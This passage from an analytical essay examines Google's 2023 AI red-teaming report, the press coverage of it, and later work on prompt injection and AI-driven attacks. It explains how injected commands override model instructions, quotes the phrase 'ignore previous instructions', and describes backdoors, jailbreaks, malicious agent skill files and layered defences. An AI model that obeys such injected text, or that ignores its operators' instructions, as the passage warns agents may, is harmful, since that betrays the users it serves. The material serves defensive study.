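| Adversarial examples | Train and test the model on altered inputs | Alterations unlike those in training |

Classic controls are strongest when the attacker needs something that ordinary users lack, such as permission to edit a model or a copy of its files. They are weaker when the attacker only does what any user or website owner may do, such as send an email, upload a photo, ask a question or publish a page. Exfiltration can take either form. Access restrictions protect a model's files well, but they are weaker against distillation, which looks much like ordinary customer use. The distillation campaigns of 2026 also used fraudulent accounts to hide.

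For training data extraction, Fabian and Crisp mention differential privacy, a specialist's tool rather than a classic control. It adds carefully measured noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the finished model.

Adversarial examples fit the third lesson worst. The only defences Google lists against them are adversarial training and testing, which are machine-learning techniques. According to Sinha and colleagues, researchers have studied such attacks on image classifiers for over a decade but made little progress in making models robust. Fabian and Crisp don't mention adversarial examples among the attacks that may require layers of defence, although their list ends in "etc."

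Still, a control can be valuable without stopping the attack. If a company has a person review the photos that its filter classifies with the least confidence, or limits how many uploads a new account can make, an attacker gets fewer chances to find an image that works. "Significantly mitigate" fairly describes this effect, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the controls solve the problem.

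### Why prompt injection is the hard case

In its June 2023 summary of SAIF, Google suggested that organisations adapt defences against SQL injection, such as cleaning and limiting the input, to protect against prompt injection. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he argues that it leads developers to expect a fix that may never come.

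A database can keep commands separate from outside text, but a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in this process separates commands from other text. Developers can put labels around outside text, such as an email, or train the model to prioritize their own instructions. Both make the model more likely to follow the developers' instructions over those in the outside text, but an attacker can look for wording that overcomes this tendency.

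An input filter can delete "ignore previous instructions", but attackers can rephrase it in countless ways. Developers also cannot keep suspicious text away from the model entirely, because a phishing detector has to read an email to judge it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues agree that defences can only reduce the risk, and advise developers to assume that a model that receives untrusted input may produce any output. But they are more hopeful about the long run. They expect prompt injection to become like the buffer overflow, an old software flaw that still exists but that layers of defence now largely contain. David C draws the opposite conclusion from the same example, because engineers could fix the underlying cause of buffer overflows by keeping data and instructions apart in memory, and current language models offer no equivalent. On present designs, David C's case against a cure is stronger.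 Bullwinkel and colleagues could still be right that the damage can be contained, if developers limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

David C mainly recommends safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement. One simple rule is that a model reading text from an outsider should have no more privileges than the outsider. An assistant that summarises a stranger's email would then be unable to open private files, whatever instructions the email contained. Traditional monitoring can also help detect prompt attacks. Attackers usually need several attempts, so a run of failed requests to other software may reveal one who is still practising.

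Classic controls can stop a model from acting on a malicious instruction, even though they can't make it ignore the instruction. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a design by Google engineers that takes this approach. The design gives agents verified identities, runs them in a sandbox (an environment sealed off from other systems) and checks their inputs and outputs against fixed rules.

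Such limits make an assistant less useful. If it loses access to your calendar whenever it reads a stranger's email, it can't arrange the meeting that the email asks for. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) acknowledge in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that traditional restrictions lack the awareness of context that a versatile agent needs, but they also write that a model's own judgement is too easy to manipulate. They recommend combining the two, for example by letting an agent work freely on routine steps but requiring a person to confirm a large payment. This is consistent with what Fabian and Crisp wrote in 2023, but less reassuring than their third lesson on its own.

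Fabian and Crisp don't explain what they mean by "layering multiple security models" against prompt attacks. They could mean several AI models checking one another or several kinds of protection. Google has since built both. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes how the company protects the Gemini features in Gmail, Docs and its other office software. The post builds on Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025).

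Google collects new attacks from its red teams, from automated testing, from outside researchers whom it pays for their findings, and from public reports. It generates variants of each attack and uses them to update several defences:

- fixed rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action, removing dangerous links and restricting which tools an agent may use in succession;
- machine-learning models, which Google retrains on the new variants;
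- language models that act as a further check, whose instructions Google revises;
- Gemini itself, which Google trains to disregard commands hidden in the material it reads.

The fixed rules are the quickest to change, so Google can block a particular attack while it retrains the models. It then simulates attacks with and without each improvement to measure the difference.

Gavish writes that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Two months later, Ariel Fogel, speaking from outside Google for OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

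In 2023, when Help Net Security asked Fabian about findings without simple fixes, he replied that Google doesn't launch a feature if it can't do so safely. Google has since put Gemini into Gmail and Docs while describing prompt injection as a continuing problem, so "safely" must mean at a risk the company considers acceptable. Customers have little way to judge that risk. Gavish reports that training Gemini to resist injected commands has lowered the success rate of attacks, but doesn't give the rate before or after.

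## How the report was received and what followed

Security and technology outlets covered the report in July and August 2023, almost entirely by summarising it. SecurityWeek's *Google Creates Red Team to Test Attacks Against AI Systems* retold the stories of the scammer's invisible text, John Doe's job interview and the student with the essay grader, then listed the report's lessons. MediaPost's *Google: What Is A Red Team?* was labelled "Commentary" but offered no opinion. None of the articles discussed here quoted an outside expert or addressed how often the team's attacks had succeeded. The new information came from Google itself, through two interviews with Fabian in The Register and Help Net Security.

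All of the summaries also left out two of the report's more useful points: Fabian and Crisp expected most attacks on real AI systems to be ordinary cyberattacks, and they distinguished red teaming from adversarial testing.

### How the list of attacks changed meaning

Fabian and Crisp chose six attacks they considered realistic, but described only model theft as already happening. Yet Security Boulevard's *Google Launches Red Team to Secure AI Systems Against Attacks* listed four of the six as techniques that "have been used by malicious groups" and said "bad actors" also used the other two.

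Elizabeth Montalbano's article for Dark Reading accurately begins by saying that the attacks "can occur against real-world AI systems". The headline, *Google Categorizes 6 Real-World AI Attacks to Prepare for Now*, changed the meaning slightly by applying "real-world" to the attacks instead of the systems. Montalbano also credited Google's team with uncovering training data extraction, although Fabian and Crisp cite the 2020 paper by Carlini and colleagues for it. GBHackers published a very similar account, which said the AI red team had started about ten years earlier, apparently confusing it with Google's security red team.

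ZDNET wrote that the report outlined "the most common TTPs used by attackers". The article also quoted Fabian telling The Register that little was known about real attackers and that his team was instead "more trying to anticipate where will real-world adversaries go next." Other outlets drew on the same interview, including Tech Newsday, whose *Google’s AI Red Team fights against machine learning attacks* (2023) called prompt injection "one of the most common AI attacks".

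Google's wording made it easy to misread the list as one of common attacks on AI systems. The heading, "Common Types of Red Team Attacks on AI Systems", refers to attacks that red teams commonly simulate, but readers can easily overlook the words "red team". SecurityWeek shortened the phrase to "common types of attacks", and a subheading in Montalbano's article reads "6 Common Attacks on Modern AI Systems". Royal Hansen described the list better in an interview with Venables that week, as techniques that attackers "are likely to use".

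ZDNET and the Digital Journal article *Businesses love AI — but so do hackers* both mistakenly explained a backdoor as a hidden way around authentication, which is what the word usually means in ordinary software. The backdoor in the report's essay grader only changes the grades; it doesn't let anyone log in. A defender who had learned the term from ZDNET might look for an intruder and not check who had last retrained the model.

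SiliconANGLE ended its article with two sentences that it credited to the report ("the report concludes"), but both came from Fabian's blog post. The report contains a nearly identical version of one. The other, which recommends regular red team exercises for every organisation, isn't in the report.

These mistakes could have affected how companies spent their money. Someone who read only the press would have thought criminals were already using six exotic techniques. They might then have bought protection against adversarial examples before securing staff accounts, even though Fabian and Crisp's forecast supported the opposite order.

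### The White House commitments

On 21 July, two days after the report came out, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first commitment was to carry out red teaming. Google had released its report at a conference with a fixed date, so the timing may be a coincidence. Fabian and Crisp don't mention the commitments, but Security Boulevard covered them together with the report.

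The companies promised broader work than Fabian and Crisp describe. According to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), they committed to "internal and external red-teaming" in areas including misuse, societal risks and national security. The White House said independent experts would do part of the testing, whereas Google's AI Red Team is internal.

The two kinds of work overlap where somebody wants to cause harm. A tester who checks whether a chatbot would help a terrorist make a biological weapon can imagine an adversary, but one who wants to use the model rather than break into it. Many societal risks, such as a model treating one group of people worse than another, involve no adversary. The law firm WilmerHale explained red teaming to its readers as simulating attacks or misuse in order to prevent them, which fits Google's definition better than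 it fits the commitment.

### Whether the narrow definition took hold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, defined red teaming much more broadly than Google's report had. The order used the term for structured testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* noted that this definition was not limited to security and did not necessarily require adversarial attacks. An engineer who compared a chatbot's career advice to men and women could therefore be red teaming under the order, but would be doing adversarial testing at most in Fabian and Crisp's terms.

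President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but red teaming has remained part of federal policy. Executive Order 14409 later set up a voluntary framework for advanced AI. Companies that join may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Some security specialists disliked this wider use of the term. In the summary of a 2024 conference talk, printed in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, Sven Cattell complained of a new wave of "AI red teamers" who didn't know the history of their field. He wrote that some were protecting brands by making it harder for language models to say bad things and others were testing for bias, but that neither was really red teaming, "as there isn't an adversary".

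Cattell included himself among those who had abused the term, because he had organised the "misnamed" Generative Red Team at DEF CON in August 2023. The AI Village hosted this event, in which members of the public tried to make language models misbehave. Brunner and colleagues presented Google's narrower definition at the AI Village during the same convention. Both took place within weeks of the report, but the public event attracted far more attention.

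Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want an even broader definition. They object that security specialists, and now AI red teams, have turned red teaming into "strictly an adversarial exercise". They trace red teaming to a Prussian war game of 1812 and see it as a way to think critically about a plan, preferably before it is carried out. Like Fabian and Crisp, they cite Zenko's book, but they are closer to his broad view of the practice. They would have red teams examine an AI system at seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement, and include policy experts and ethicists as well as engineers.

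In the report's essay-grading example, Google's team would take the grader as given and play a student who wants a better mark. A team that followed Majumdar and colleagues would instead start by asking whether the school should grade essays with AI at all. Later it would ask whether the grader was unfair to some pupils, and what would happen to the essays once the school stopped using it.

Somebody should ask these questions, but schools and companies already have other names for much of this work, such as risk assessment and data protection. A simulated attack also gives a clearer result than a general review, because the attacker either reaches the goal or doesn't. Majumdar and colleagues are more convincing in their main complaint, that most AI red teams look for flaws in the model and neglect the system around it, and here they agree with Google. They also think that ordinary structured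 tests could replace much of what people call red teaming and could run automatically, which is close to Fabian and Crisp's view of adversarial testing.

Researchers have mostly continued to use "red teaming" loosely. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one model produces attacks on the application being tested and another judges whether each attack worked. This setup doesn't require an attacker with a particular goal, so Fabian and Crisp would probably call it automated adversarial testing. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing the security of AI systems, treats the two terms as synonyms, referring to "red teaming, or adversarial testing".

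The term "AI red teaming" now covers so much that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper about comparing the success rates of attacks, discusses only jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) in depth. Customers have a similar problem, because a company that announces its product has passed red teaming may have spent a month simulating a criminal group or one night running automated prompts.

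The idea behind Google's definition has won more agreement than the definition itself. Sinha and colleagues also want red teams to start from a specific attacker with goals and resources, and they criticise AI red teams for rarely doing so. They repeat the complaint that jailbreak researchers celebrate getting a model to reveal forbidden information without checking whether an attacker could have found it with a web search. Brunner and colleagues assume that attackers behave economically, which raises the same question. But security red teams had worked from specific attackers long before 2023, so Sinha and colleagues' agreement with Google isn't evidence that the report influenced them.

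### Who has used the report

No substantial independent critique of the report seems to have appeared, and researchers and governments seem to have made little use of it. Papers by Sinha and colleagues and by Majumdar and colleagues discuss questions the report raises without citing it. Both cite Microsoft's paper on testing its products and an OpenAI paper on working with outside red teamers. One likely reason is that Microsoft described real operations, which others can analyse, whereas Fabian and Crisp offered definitions and invented scenarios. Academics may also not have come across the report, because it was a company publication that accompanied a product framework.

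Google has kept referring to the work, usually through the blog post. The developer guide *Safety* and the policy paper *How AI Can Reverse Defender's Dilemma* both link to the post, and Metacast's *EP230 AI Red Teaming*, a listing for an episode of Google's security podcast, includes it as a resource. The post doesn't contain the definition of red teaming, so these links have probably done little to spread that definition.

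### From AI as the target to AI as the attacker

In August 2026 Fabian followed up with a post mainly about people who use AI agents to attack any kind of system, whereas the 2023 report is about people who attack AI systems. He writes that the red team's mission, to prepare organisations for real attackers, hasn't changed.

He doesn't expect every attacker to adopt agents equally fast. A group that has spent months getting into one carefully chosen network has good reason to hesitate, because an unpredictable agent might reveal the group's presence. Ransomware gangs, and criminals who break into networks to sell the access, care more about volume and speed. They can accept agents' mistakes if using agents lets them attack many more victims with fewer people.

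For defenders, Fabian worries most about speed. An agent that gets into a network can read the company's documentation to find its way around, and may finish its attack before a human analyst has looked at the alert. It can also quickly find weak passwords, login details left on a disk, and accounts with more access than they need. Many of these are the ordinary weaknesses Fabian and Crisp had in mind in 2023 when they predicted that most attacks would be run-of-the-mill.

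Fabian still sees AI as partly a target. He expects attackers to write malicious skill files for other people's agents, and warns that whatever a company installs to help its own agents work efficiently will also help an intruder's agents. Defenders may also struggle to tell an employee's agent from an intruder's, since both might read the same files at the same speed.

He mainly advises red teams to build their own attacking agent. They can start by automating one step of an exercise they already run by hand, such as gathering information about the target or moving from one computer to another. They then add a module with each exercise and connect the modules with a coordinating program. He writes that after a handful of operations, the team should be able to simulate a complete attack by agents. This is still red teaming in the report's sense, because the agent imitates a particular kind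 of attacker from the first step to the goal. The agent could also make such exercises much cheaper to repeat.

Fabian says that careful attackers distrust agents because agents are unpredictable, but he doesn't discuss the risk of a red team running one in its own company's network. Google forbids its human red teamers to touch real customer data. A team that follows his advice would need to enforce such rules with technical limits, because an agent may misread or ignore an instruction.

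As in 2023, Fabian is relying largely on prediction. He writes that concrete intelligence about what attackers are building is "currently limited", and extrapolates from current trends. He has become more cautious about where those trends lead. In 2023 he told The Register that machine learning "absolutely favors defenders" in the long term, because developers would use it to remove weaknesses before releasing software. In 2026 he concedes that attackers seem to have the advantage so far. His hopes for defenders rest on their knowledge of their own networks and on their using agents before attackers do.
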